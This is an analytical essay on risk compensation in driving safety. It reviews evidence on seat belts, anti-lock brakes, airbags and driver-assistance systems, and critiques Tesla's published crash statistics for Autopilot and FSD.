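Peltzman no longer defends the study's statistics. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He also said his critics accept the basic theory and argue only about the size of the response. This slightly overstates the agreement, since Robertson found no response at all, but it fairly describes most of the later research.

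### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a much stronger claim. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people have a target level of risk they are willing to accept. They compare this target with the risk they feel they are running and change their behavior until the two match, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature.

Peltzman's driver stops speeding up at 70 mph because the next increase in speed would cost more than it gains, while Wilde's driver keeps speeding up until the expected loss is back to $13.00, a little above 75 mph. For Wilde's driver, the offset share is therefore 100% for any device. Wilde concluded that safety measures work in the long run only if they lower the level of risk that drivers target, for example by rewarding people who have not crashed.

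His supporters' favorite evidence comes from Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first but, in Vrolix's account, were back at their old level within about a year. This fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler idea that people drive carefully on roads that feel strange and relax as they get used to them.

Most researchers reject risk homeostasis, partly because it is hard to test. Wilde didn't explain in detail how people set their target level of risk, and nobody has a good way to measure it. If a safety measure permanently reduces deaths, a defender of the theory can always say that the target must have fallen too. In the US, the target would have had to fall a long way, because road deaths per head dropped by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, while cars and roads became safer.

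It is also hard to see how the thermostat could work for rare events. A driver would need many lifetimes of driving to notice from experience that the chance of a fatal crash had fallen by a fifth. People can notice better brakes or a wider road, and may respond to them, but there is no reason for that response to exactly cancel the benefit.

### Other reasons a safety gain can shrink

Moral hazard, the concept closest to risk compensation, arises when someone can shift the consequences of carelessness onto another party who can't monitor their behavior. Insurance is the standard case. A driver with full coverage may take less care because the insurer pays for repairs, even though the car is no safer. A driver who speeds up when wearing a seat belt still risks injury himself. The two concepts overlap when the extra speed endangers pedestrians, because the driver gets the benefit while pedestrians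 bear part of the risk.

Exposure can also grow without anybody feeling safer, as when people drive more because cars have become cheaper to run. The tired workers are a mixed case, since they increase their exposure by making more trips but do so because they feel protected.

Reliable automation can also make people inattentive, even when they haven't decided to take more risk. Vrolix describes a 1997 study by Stanton and colleagues of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The twelve drivers went no faster with it and followed no more closely, but when the system failed, four of them hit the car in front. Measurements of speed and following distance would have shown no compensation. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2024) notes that modern driver assistance can replace a driver's attention far more than seat belts or airbags can.

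Loss of skill develops more slowly than risk compensation and becomes apparent when the help is gone. A driver who goes fast because of good brakes can slow down the same day in a car without them, but a driver who hasn't parked unaided for five years can't regain that skill by deciding to be careful.

All of these can produce the same disappointing crash total, so you can't tell from an offset share which is responsible. But the remedies differ. Checking the driver's eyes may help with inattention, but it won't stop an alert driver from following too closely.

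### When people compensate

Vrolix sets out four conditions that, according to Hedlund, make risk compensation more likely. The person has to notice the safety measure. It has to change how the task feels or how safe they think they are. They need a motive, something they want to do with the extra safety. And they need enough control over their own behavior to do it. If any of these is missing, Hedlund expected little or no compensation.

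A driver can't see a reinforced door frame, so has no reason to respond to it. A worker on a machine that runs at one fixed speed may feel safer behind a new guard but can't work faster. Drivers have a lot of freedom in how they drive, since police enforce most traffic laws loosely.

Other researchers add that people compensate more for equipment that prevents crashes than for equipment that reduces injuries. Lund and O'Neill explained in 1986 that better brakes give the driver feedback on ordinary trips, whereas a padded dashboard does nothing noticeable until a crash. By this reasoning, anti-lock brakes should produce a good deal of compensation and airbags very little. Seat belts should fall somewhere in between, because people feel them but they don't change how the car handles.

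Tesla's FSD meets all four conditions for a tired driver. It is visible on the screen, it takes over the steering, and it offers a way to get home that night. The driver is also free to set out, and a camera is the main check on the driver after that. Compensation is therefore likely, but the conditions don't indicate how large it will be.

### Seat belts

According to the figures Vrolix gives, wearing a seat belt cuts a front-seat occupant's chance of dying by 40% to 50%. Most of the evidence on risk compensation comes from mandatory seat belt laws, because they changed the habits of whole populations on known dates.

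Several early studies found the pattern that Peltzman's model predicts. Britain's seat belt law took effect at the end of January 1983. Harvey and Durbin examined monthly casualties from 1969 to 1984 and estimated that the law reduced casualties among car drivers by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes. In the United States, Evans and Graham used data from all 50 states for 1975 to 1987 and found that belt laws cut deaths in cars by about 8%. Because this was close to what engineers had predicted, Evans and Graham rejected risk homeostasis. But in states where police could fine people for not wearing a belt only after stopping them for something else, pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7% and cyclist deaths by 14.3%.

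Percentages like these make the offset look larger than it is, because far more people die inside cars than outside them. In the US in the 1980s and 1990s, roughly 35,000 people a year died in cars and 5,000 died outside them. With those figures, an 8% fall in deaths inside cars would prevent 2,800 deaths a year, and a 10% rise in deaths outside them would add 500. People outside cars would be much worse off, but total deaths would still fall, because the added deaths would offset only about 18% of those prevented.

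Even that offset may not be real. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), point out that people choose whether to buckle up and are more likely to do so when driving is dangerous. High belt use can therefore accompany high death rates even if belts make nobody careless. To account for this, Cohen and Einav used data on belt use and deaths in every state from 1983 to 1997. They estimated how much each law raised belt use, then looked at how deaths changed with that increase alone.

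Deaths among car occupants fell, with each additional percentage point of belt use saving about 136 lives a year. The researchers found no significant change in deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They reproduced some earlier findings of risk compensation, but these disappeared once they accounted for the fact that people choose whether to wear a belt.

Yet belts saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal figure was 5,536. The formula then gives an offset share of 46% to 73%. If risk compensation caused a gap that large, we would expect more deaths outside cars. Perhaps the government's estimate was too high, or the last people to start wearing belts differed from those who already did. Belted drivers may also have had more crashes that killed only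 themselves or their passengers, which a count of pedestrian deaths would miss.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths in cars by 5% to 9%. In their main results, deaths outside cars again did not change significantly. But when they gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates showed a significant increase in those deaths after states moved to this stricter enforcement, so a small amount of compensation is still possible.

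Streff and Geller had people drive go-karts and found that those who started without a belt sped up after putting one on. Janssen found the same on a Dutch freeway among people who didn't normally wear belts, and at a follow-up they were still driving faster and tended to follow more closely. But when belt use in Newfoundland rose from 16% to 77% after a belt law, researchers found no sign of faster driving or closer following compared with Nova Scotia, which had no law. A belt can therefore make some people drive faster, though the Newfoundland result suggests that the effect won't always be visible on ordinary roads.

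Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, criticize studies that use only police reports of crashes, a popular kind of evidence that can't detect risk compensation. Suppose seat belts halve the chance of dying in a crash but make drivers crash 10% more often. Crash reports will show a 50% benefit, but deaths will fall by only 45%, because 0.5 × 1.1 is 0.55. Crash tests can't detect compensation either, because they don't include drivers' decisions, such as whether to drive through a snowstorm. Maheshri and Winston put more trust in data for whole states, such as Cohen and Einav's, although it can answer only a limited set of questions.

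### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking in a hard stop, so the driver can still steer. They are a good test of risk compensation because drivers can feel the effect and have an obvious use for it. In a Canadian study of 81 people, Grant and Smiley found that those who had experienced the extra control drove faster through a curve and braked harder than those who had not.

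In the best-known trial, at a Munich taxi company, Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared cabs with anti-lock brakes to otherwise identical cabs without them. The cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference could have been due to chance. Their drivers went faster, took curves more sharply, held their lane less accurately and got into more situations that required quick action to avoid a collision. In a further year of accident records, the two groups did not differ overall, but the cabs with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

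This is about as close to a full offset as the research on cars gets. However, the trial covered a single taxi fleet, which has too few accidents to rule out a modest benefit, and professional drivers have a stronger motive than most people to drive fast, because it saves them time. In Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on the airport road and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed 2.2 seconds behind the next car, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without, a difference of 15 meters at 90 km/h.

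Crash records for ordinary drivers are also disappointing, but they don't all point to compensation. Evans and Gerrish examined two-car crashes in five US states. On wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, so there was almost no net change. The increase in hits from behind doesn't require drivers with anti-lock brakes to be careless, because a car that stops faster is harder for a car with worse brakes to avoid. Their result for dry roads is more suggestive of compensation. When both cars were moving, cars with anti-lock brakes were 23% more likely to hit the car ahead, with a margin of 15 percentage points either way.

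Farmer and colleagues compared General Motors cars from just before and just after anti-lock brakes became standard. With the new brakes, fewer pedestrians and people in other vehicles died, but crashes fatal to the cars' own occupants rose by 24%, especially those where the car rolled over or left the road. Peltzman's theory predicts the opposite, with safer occupants and more danger for everyone else. Drivers may have taken bends too fast, or they may have jerked the wheel in an emergency, which does little when the front wheels are locked but can send a car off the road when they aren't. In Australia, Delaney and Newstead likewise found fewer crashes of some kinds, 36% more run-off-the-road crashes, and no overall change.

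### Airbags

An airbag gives the driver no feedback until it inflates, so Hedlund's conditions predict little compensation, but some researchers have reported a lot. Hoffer and Millner compared insurance claims for 21 car models that gained a driver's airbag in 1991 with claims for other cars, before and after the change. Relative to the other cars, injury claims became more frequent for 16 of the models and collision damage claims for 18. In later work with Peterson, they added fatal crashes in Virginia and concluded that people drove cars with airbags more aggressively and that this seemed to cancel the protection for the driver.

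The injury claims are weak evidence because an inflating airbag can cause minor injuries that lead to claims. The collision claims are harder to explain that way, but the researchers could not see who was buying the cars. If people who expected to crash were more likely to choose airbags, or if a restyled model attracted faster drivers, claims would rise even though no individual drove differently. The Virginia data include only people who crashed, which is the problem Maheshri and Winston describe.

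Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering studied airbags and anti-lock brakes in 2006. According to Maheshri and Winston's summary of the study, increases in risky driving appeared to offset the technical benefits of early versions of both. The study is the strongest modern support for a nearly full offset in ordinary cars. It is less decisive for airbags than for brakes, because people may plausibly not respond to equipment they never feel working.

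The Fraser Institute quotes a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison of a NASCAR rule that required drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. Accidents per race rose after the rule, as Peltzman would expect of drivers with every reason to trade added safety for speed. But the device almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers. Riskier driving would therefore seem to more than offset the safety gain if an evaluator counted crashes, but hardly offset it at all if the evaluator counted injured drivers.

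### How much of the gain people use up

Counting studies can't reliably show how often each size of offset occurs, because the studies measure different outcomes and many share the same flaws. The better-designed studies still allow a rough ranking. For seat belts, the offset is usually small or absent. For the first US vehicle standards, it was probably partial at most, since Peltzman's finding of a full offset held up poorly when others redid the work.

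Full or nearly full offsets are less common. The best evidence for them comes from anti-lock brakes, for which several data sets show no overall reduction in crashes. Some of the lost benefit came from cars behind that could not stop in time, and perhaps some from drivers steering off the road, so risk compensation accounts for less than the full loss. Airbags may be another example, but the evidence is more doubtful.

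Offsets of more than 100% mostly appear in particular kinds of crash, such as those in which a car leaves the road, but a few studies report them for all crashes combined. Calkins and Zlatoper found that US belt laws were associated with more road deaths in 1988, and Risa found that higher belt use in Norway was associated with more injuries to drivers, motorcyclists and pedestrians. Cohen and Einav argue that the positive link in an earlier version of Risa's work probably arose because people buckle up where driving is dangerous.

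Nearly all of these studies concern equipment that protects people on drives they would have made anyway. Someone might drive 5 mph faster because they are wearing a seat belt, but few people take a trip because the car has belts. The offset from seat belts is therefore a poor estimate of the offset from a product that can persuade an exhausted person to drive home.

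## How driver assistance changes driving and crashes

Driver assistance ranges from equipment most drivers hardly notice to software that does most of the driving. Emergency braking, lane-keeping assistance and warnings act briefly when a sensor detects trouble. Adaptive cruise control and lane centering work continuously, and partial automation combines the two. Lane centering keeps the car in the middle of the lane, whereas lane-keeping assistance only nudges a drifting car back.

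Hedlund's conditions imply that people will compensate more for the continuous systems, because drivers notice them on every trip and can turn their freed attention to something else. Emergency braking, like airbags, should change behavior very little because drivers rarely notice it. Some researchers have tested these predictions by counting crashes, and others by recording how people drive.

### What a comparison between cars includes

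Suppose emergency braking would prevent 40 of every 100 crashes if people drove as before, but owners follow a little more closely and have 5 extra crashes. Cars with the system then have 65 crashes for every 100 among similar cars without it. A researcher can find the correct net reduction of 35% by comparing the two groups, without measuring anyone's following distance. Maheshri and colleagues say that riskier driving doesn't bias the estimate in their study of driver assistance in Texas, because it is part of the effect they want to measure.

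Crashes per car reflect everything owners do differently when they have driver assistance, including how much they drive. If they drive more, crashes per mile leave out the effect of the extra miles.

Another common method, quasi-induced exposure, doesn't need mileage data. Researchers divide the number of crashes a system is meant to prevent by the number of crashes it shouldn't affect, then compare this ratio between cars with and without the system. Closer following causes more of the first kind of crash, so it raises the ratio. But if people drive more because they have the system, both kinds of crash increase in proportion and the ratio stays the same, so the method can't detect the extra trips the system enabled.

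### Crash counts for emergency braking and lane-keeping

The evidence is strongest for emergency braking. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, matched nine manufacturers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. Using quasi-induced exposure, it estimated that emergency braking prevented 49% of rear-end crashes and 55% of those with at least moderate injuries. Newer versions prevented more crashes than older ones. Owners would have to drive almost twice as much to cancel a reduction of this size, and there is no reason to think emergency braking makes anyone do that.

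The effects on other crashes were much smaller. Braking systems that detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with people outside cars by 8.5%. Lane departure warnings alone had no significant effect on single-vehicle crashes in which the car left the road. Cars that also had lane-keeping assistance had 5.3% fewer of these crashes, and cars that had lane centering as well had 4.4% fewer. For crashes with at least moderate injuries, the reductions were 9.2% without lane centering and 10.6% with it. Lane centering, the only one of the three systems that works continuously, therefore added no clear benefit. The PARTS data showed which features each car had but not whether they were on.

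The Texas study is better suited to measuring the net effect because it counts accidents without dividing them by miles. Maheshri and colleagues combined records of all vehicles registered in the state from 2010 to 2018 with all police-reported accidents, and compared versions, or trims, of the same model. For example, the most expensive trim of the Acura MDX got driver assistance in model year 2015, the middle trim got it in 2018, and the cheapest trim never got it during the study. If accidents fell more for the most expensive trim than for the others from 2015 onward, assistance is a likely reason.

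The packages included emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, lane departure warnings and blind-spot systems. Single-vehicle accidents fell by 14% and accidents with other vehicles by 11%. Fatal single-vehicle accidents fell by about a third. For fatal accidents with other vehicles, the best estimate was almost no change, but the data were compatible with anything from a 22% reduction to a 28% increase.

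Maheshri and colleagues suggest that a lane departure warning could wake a drowsy driver before the car hits a wall. That would be the kind of rescue in dispute, but accident counts can't show how often it happens.

Their comparison cannot separate the effect of assistance from that of anything else that reached the same trim in the same year, such as better headlights. This could help explain why their estimate for fatal single-vehicle accidents is so much larger than the PARTS figures for cars leaving the road, though the two studies also measure somewhat different accidents. A change in buyers is a less likely explanation, because marketing data on more than 200,000 owners showed that people who bought a trim once it had assistance differed only slightly from earlier buyers in most respects.

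Insurance claims provide a test of Peltzman's prediction that protected drivers endanger other people. His model would predict that cars with driver assistance have more liability claims, which pay for harm the driver causes to others. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organization of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), studied Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023, and IIHS summarized the results in *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026). Cars with emergency braking alone had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 9% fewer for injuries to other people. With the largest package of driver assistance features, property claims were 39% lower and injury claims 21% lower, though the 21% drop was not statistically significant.

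Some of the added reductions came from better versions of the same equipment, since the larger packages were on newer cars. Much of the fall in property claims came from automatic braking in reverse, which prevents minor collisions in parking lots. The study also can't isolate the effect of adaptive cruise control, because Mazda introduced it in the same package as lane departure warnings and automatic high beams (HLDI, 2025).

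One package added Driver Attention Alert, which is meant to detect tired or distracted drivers, but the addition did not reduce claims further. The alert activates only after about 20 minutes of driving at 41 to 86 mph, so IIHS suggests it may come on too rarely to matter. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a message such as "Take a break" would keep most tired drivers off the road.

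### Warnings that change how people drive

Each warning lasts only a moment, but drivers get them often enough to change their habits. Yang, Agarwal and Konana (2025) studied these habits in *General Behavioral Impact of Smart System Warnings*, using data from a large carmaker's onboard sensors. The sample was 195,743 vehicles sold in 2018 and 2019, according to Texas McCombs' *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire*.

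Cars with blind-spot detection had 9.34% fewer speeding events a day and 6.76% fewer hard-braking events than cars with no assistance. Cars with lane departure and forward collision warnings had 5.34% more speeding and 5.65% more hard braking than cars with no assistance. According to Texas McCombs, each additional month with blind-spot detection reduced speeding by another 0.40%, while each additional month with lane departure warnings increased it by another 0.32%.

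Yang and colleagues think the difference is due to urgency. They argue that a blind-spot warning gives the driver time to think and learn from it, whereas a collision alarm demands an instant reaction, which teaches the driver little and encourages risk compensation. This is plausible, but onboard sensors record only speed and braking, so they can't show what the driver was thinking. Work Truck describes a trial that suggests urgent warnings can also improve driving. Volunteers drove for four weeks with a silent warning system and then for eight weeks with the alerts on. The rate of situations that triggered a forward collision alert fell by 30% among urban drivers and 45% among rural ones, and lane departure alerts fell by even more. The volunteers also received a weekly safety score, which may account for part of the improvement.

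Even in the larger study, urgent warnings improved safety overall. New Atlas reports that collisions were 15% lower with forward collision and lane departure warnings and 19% lower with blind-spot monitoring. Yang and colleagues estimate that extra hard braking reduced the safety benefit of the urgent warnings by 1.71%, and extra speeding by 1.66%. If these are percentages of the benefit, the offset share is about 3%. If they are percentage points of the collision rate, collisions would have fallen by about 18.4% without the change in behavior, which makes the offset share 18%. On either reading, drivers did more hard braking and speeding but still had fewer collisions.

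### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Insurance researchers were initially optimistic about partial automation. In an early bulletin, HLDI concluded that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes, but called for more research into how. In 2021, with more data, HLDI found that emergency braking on the Nissan Rogue reduced property damage claims by 8%, and that adding adaptive cruise control or partial automation made no further difference. Partial automation made no further difference on BMWs either. HLDI measured claims per insured year, so its results would include any crashes that resulted from people driving more.

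HLDI's claims data cover all kinds of roads, but drivers use partial automation mostly on highways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, therefore used police reports from 17 states to study highway crashes that partial automation might prevent, in which a car hits the one ahead or drifts out of its lane. As a check, she repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely have the system on. The table compares crash rates per mile for Rogues with partial automation to those for Rogues that had only emergency braking (for rear-end crashes) or lane-keeping assistance (for lane departures).

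| Type of crash | Highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the car ahead | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Drifting out of the lane | 25% lower | 31% lower |

The differences are larger on slow roads than on highways. Partial automation can hardly be responsible for the differences on slow roads, so something else about these cars or their owners probably made them safer. Cicchino suspects headlights, partly because the difference in lane departures on highways was greater in the dark. The owners may also have been more careful, or done more of their driving on highways. The highway column is therefore weaker evidence for partial automation than it looks on its own, and both of its figures are at the edge of statistical significance. For BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on lane departures. Cicchino also cites a study of General Motors cars by Leslie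 and colleagues that found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk with Super Cruise.

IIHS president David Harkey has compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024). The comparison fits the benefits that researchers have been able to show, but unlike those features, partial automation can tempt drivers to stop watching the road.

Partial automation may have an effect when it is on even if studies find no measurable benefit. In data Cicchino describes, drivers never used Super Cruise in 28% of the vehicles that had it, and in the rest they used it for an average of 40% of the miles where it was available. The crashes it could prevent are also a small part of the total. In 2021, only 6% of police-reported crashes in the US were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstates. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate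 driving, it could prevent at most 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking would already prevent some of those. A benefit or harm that small would be hard to detect in a study of all crashes.

### Speed and attention

Adaptive cruise control makes speeding easy, because a driver can set a speed above the limit once and leave it there. Monfort, Reagan and colleagues (2021), in *Speeding Behavior While Using Adaptive Cruise Control and Lane Centering*, studied 40 drivers in the Boston area for four weeks each. The probability of speeding was 77% when people drove by hand, 95% when they used adaptive cruise control and 96% when they also used lane centering. Drivers who were speeding also went slightly faster with the systems on, about 7 mph over the limit instead of 6.1.

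Monfort and colleagues calculated that the higher speeds implied a 10% higher risk of a fatal crash. Bellon's news report notes that this figure came from statistical analysis, not actual crashes. It also leaves out any protection the system provides. To offset the added risk, adaptive cruise control would have to make driving at a given speed about 9% less likely to end in a fatal crash (1 / 1.10 = 0.91). That is possible given the simulator and road studies Cicchino cites, in which drivers using the system kept a longer distance from the car ahead, tailgated less and changed lanes less often.

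Gershon, Noonan and Lenneman (2025), in *The Impact of Electrification and Partial Automation on Driver Speeding Behavior*, found a similar pattern in newer cars. With funding from a Toyota research center, they recorded 24 drivers, half in Teslas with Autopilot and half in Cadillacs with Super Cruise, over about 38,000 miles. On highways, compared with driving without partial automation, periods of speeding with it lasted 2.9 times as long and drivers exceeded the limit by about 1.3 times as much.

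The longer periods of speeding may exaggerate the change in behavior. Someone driving by hand at around the speed limit drifts above and below it, which breaks speeding into short periods. A car set to 5 mph over the limit produces one long period, even if its average speed is only a little higher. Steadier driving may also be safer, since both groups accelerated and braked less with automation on. The drivers also chose when to use automation, so traffic conditions may explain part of the difference.

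Adding lane centering to adaptive cruise control barely changed speeding in the Boston study, but it seems to have a large effect on attention. In a monthlong study by IIHS and MIT's AgeLab, drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using Volvo's Pilot Assist than when driving without it. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* adds that some became more distracted as they got used to the system, while others were distracted from the start. Many Tesla drivers quickly learned the timing of Autopilot's attention reminders.

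An earlier IIHS study, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, found that after a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they had been at the beginning. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. These changes were greater than with adaptive cruise control alone. This supports the prediction that people respond more when a system takes over more of the driving, although part of the response may be a lapse of attention rather than a decision to take more risk.

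A month-long study is too short to detect a gradual loss of skill. For *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 drivers in Australia and identified four main themes: declining driving skills, changes in how drivers perceived and tolerated risk, less mental and physical involvement in driving, and adaptation to warnings. Interviews can't establish how much these changes affect crashes, but they suggest that studies of new users may miss some of the harm.

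### Where riskier driving and fewer crashes fit together

Emergency braking cuts the crashes it is meant to prevent by about half, and the drivers whose behavior clearly got worse were responding to other equipment. Urgent warnings probably make some people drive worse, but they seem to prevent more collisions than they cause. The benefit of lane departure warnings on their own is more doubtful, because PARTS found no significant reduction in the crashes they are supposed to prevent. This could be due to drivers taking more risks because they have the warnings, but it could also be due to drivers ignoring the warnings or turning them off.

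Adaptive cruise control is harder to judge because carmakers usually sell it together with emergency braking. People clearly speed more with it, but they also follow at longer distances, and it is unknown which effect is larger. HLDI found that BMWs with both systems had 25% fewer property damage claims, compared with 13% fewer for those with emergency braking alone. Cicchino later learned that the emergency braking on BMWs with adaptive cruise control used a camera as well as radar and worked at higher speeds, so better braking might explain all of the extra reduction.

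Partial automation is the most uncertain case, and the most important one for tired drivers. Its benefits and harms might both be small because people don't use it much, or it might prevent many crashes when it is on and cause about as many by letting drivers look away. Both possibilities would look the same in a comparison of cars with and without the system. To distinguish them, researchers need to know when the system was on and compare those miles with manual driving on similar roads by similar people. Even that comparison would not show which trips people took only because they had the system.

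The Texas study shows how hard it is to detect trips that people take only because their cars have driver assistance. Maheshri and colleagues used odometer readings from emissions tests to check whether people drove more once their cars had assistance. They found no clear change, but the margin of error was about 270 miles a year in either direction. If every owner made ten extra 15-mile drives a year while exhausted, each would add only 150 miles, too few to detect from the odometer readings, although those miles would be far more dangerous than average.

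Any crashes on such trips would still be in the Texas accident totals, which fell. The reduction was also about the same at different times of day, whereas a surge in tired driving should have made it smaller at night. The packages sold in Texas up to 2018 therefore probably enabled too few such trips to cancel their benefit. But those packages mainly braked, warned and controlled speed, so they gave an exhausted person much less reason to set out than a system that can steer all the way home. No study of comparable quality has counted crashes per car for such systems.

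## Claims that automated driving prevents crashes

The public argument about the safety of systems that can steer for an entire trip relies mostly on figures from the companies that make them, nearly always crashes per mile. The best known figures come from Tesla, whose drivers are supposed to supervise the system, and from Waymo, whose taxis have no driver.

### The Autosteer figure of 2017

The US auto safety regulator, NHTSA, published an early figure in January 2017, when it closed an investigation into a fatal Autopilot crash. It reported that Teslas crashed almost 40% less often after they got Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. Crashes, measured by airbag deployments, had fallen from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles.

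Quality Control Systems, a consulting firm, sued for the data behind NHTSA's claim that the crash rate of Tesla cars fell by 40% after Autosteer was installed. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, which the firm published in 2019, showed that the data did not support this claim. Most of the 43,781 cars had gaps in their mileage records, and NHTSA had in effect counted the missing miles as zero while keeping the crashes, which inflated the crash rate before Autosteer. Among the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate rose by 59% after installation. Those cars were only 13% of the total and may have been unusual, so the rise is poor evidence that Autosteer caused crashes.

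NHTSA's comparison had one advantage over the newer ones because it covered all driving after Autosteer was installed, whether or not it was on. With complete mileage, it could have detected crashes by people who had grown careless even when driving by hand. Tesla now separates miles with the system on from miles with it off.

### Tesla's public safety report

In July 2025, Tesla's chief financial officer described a car on FSD as ten times safer. Reuters examined the statistics behind this claim in May 2026. Tesla had compared crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars with federal data on all crashes that needed a tow truck, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. The federal data also had a category for airbag crashes. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, compared Tesla's airbag crashes with that category instead, Teslas on FSD or Autopilot went about three times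 as far between crashes as other cars.

Benedetti warned that this doesn't mean FSD is three times safer, because the comparison has other faults. One is that the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, so the Tesla is far more likely to have emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's methods for Reuters called the result misleading marketing.

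Tesla revised its report in November 2025. It removed data on Autopilot, which people use mainly on highways, where crashes are rarer, and now claims seven times fewer major collisions with FSD. According to Reuters, the report still compares crashes that deployed airbags with crashes that required a tow truck. If this mismatch inflates the new figure as much as it did the old one, the corrected figure would be a little over two times fewer collisions.

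Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a similar number in a different way. In *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025), he points out that Tesla's report also covers Teslas driven by hand with active safety features, such as emergency braking and lane departure avoidance. These cars went about 5 million miles between major collisions, compared with 8.9 million for Teslas using FSD and 1.5 million for the US average. For an owner deciding whether to turn FSD on, the relevant ratio is 8.9 to 5, or about 1.8.

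Koopman doesn't trust the 1.8 figure either. By his estimate, drivers had used FSD for only about 2,200 miles per equipped car over the cars' lifetimes, so they probably used it for the easier miles. Tesla's cars report crashes automatically, but a severe enough crash can destroy the equipment that sends the report, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. In the Florida lawsuit that Tesla lost in 2025, the company also claimed not to have a crash report that its car had sent.

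Koopman's list also includes Teslas from before 2014, which lack active safety features and which Tesla uses as a stand-in for the average American car. Off the highway, these Teslas went 776,000 miles between major collisions, while the average car went 505,000. Software can't explain this 35% lower crash rate, so Tesla's owners, the roads they drive on or Tesla's crash reporting must differ from the average.

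Some of Koopman's points are weaker than others. He finds it suspicious that Tesla's baseline has about three times as many crashes per mile off the highway as on it, when federal figures show death rates almost twice as high in rural areas. Both figures can be right, because rural roads are not the same as highways and crashes at higher speeds are more likely to kill. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than driving by hand.

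Tesla projects that FSD could save more than 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries a year in the United States. This assumes that an FSD-equipped Tesla replaces every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces. A sevenfold reduction would prevent six-sevenths of deaths, so saving 32,000 lives implies a starting total of about 37,000, roughly all annual US road deaths. The projection applies a ratio for airbag crashes to deaths, although Tesla's report does not count deaths separately. It also assumes that people would drive no more than they do today.

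In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised these criticisms with NHTSA in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). They also pointed out that carmakers must report certain crashes involving driver assistance, but not how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. The agency therefore cannot calculate a crash rate to check against Tesla's. The senators asked NHTSA to make carmakers report mileage, road type and operating conditions.

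Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions, and the Miami Herald reports that it did not respond to requests for comment on the letter. NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter. Tesla's published documents do address some of the objections. In its safety report, Tesla acknowledges that the average American car is over 12 years old and lacks newer equipment. Tesla also says that a car's automatic report cannot show whether somebody died. Koopman replies that the company must report deaths to NHTSA anyway and could also use data from its own insurance business.

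### The evidence file for Europe

Tesla's submission to European regulators, *Article 39*, is much more informative than its public report. It gives the number of collisions and miles behind each rate, and uses the same definition of a crash on both sides of the comparison. A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. A minor collision changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds without setting off such a restraint.

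The main study covers North America from January to October 2025. The FSD group covers miles driven with FSD on in customers' cars that have Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer. The main comparison group is manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Arterials are main through roads, and urban collectors are the busier streets within a town.

| Road | Major collisions on FSD | Million miles on FSD | Rate per million miles, FSD | Rate per million miles, by hand | Difference |
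|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 1,206 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial | 29 | 201 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 162 | 423 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local access | 49 | 82 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Minor collisions were also 48% to 59% less common on FSD. Tesla spent several months checking the data with the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. But the company concedes it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was. It describes the results as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment".

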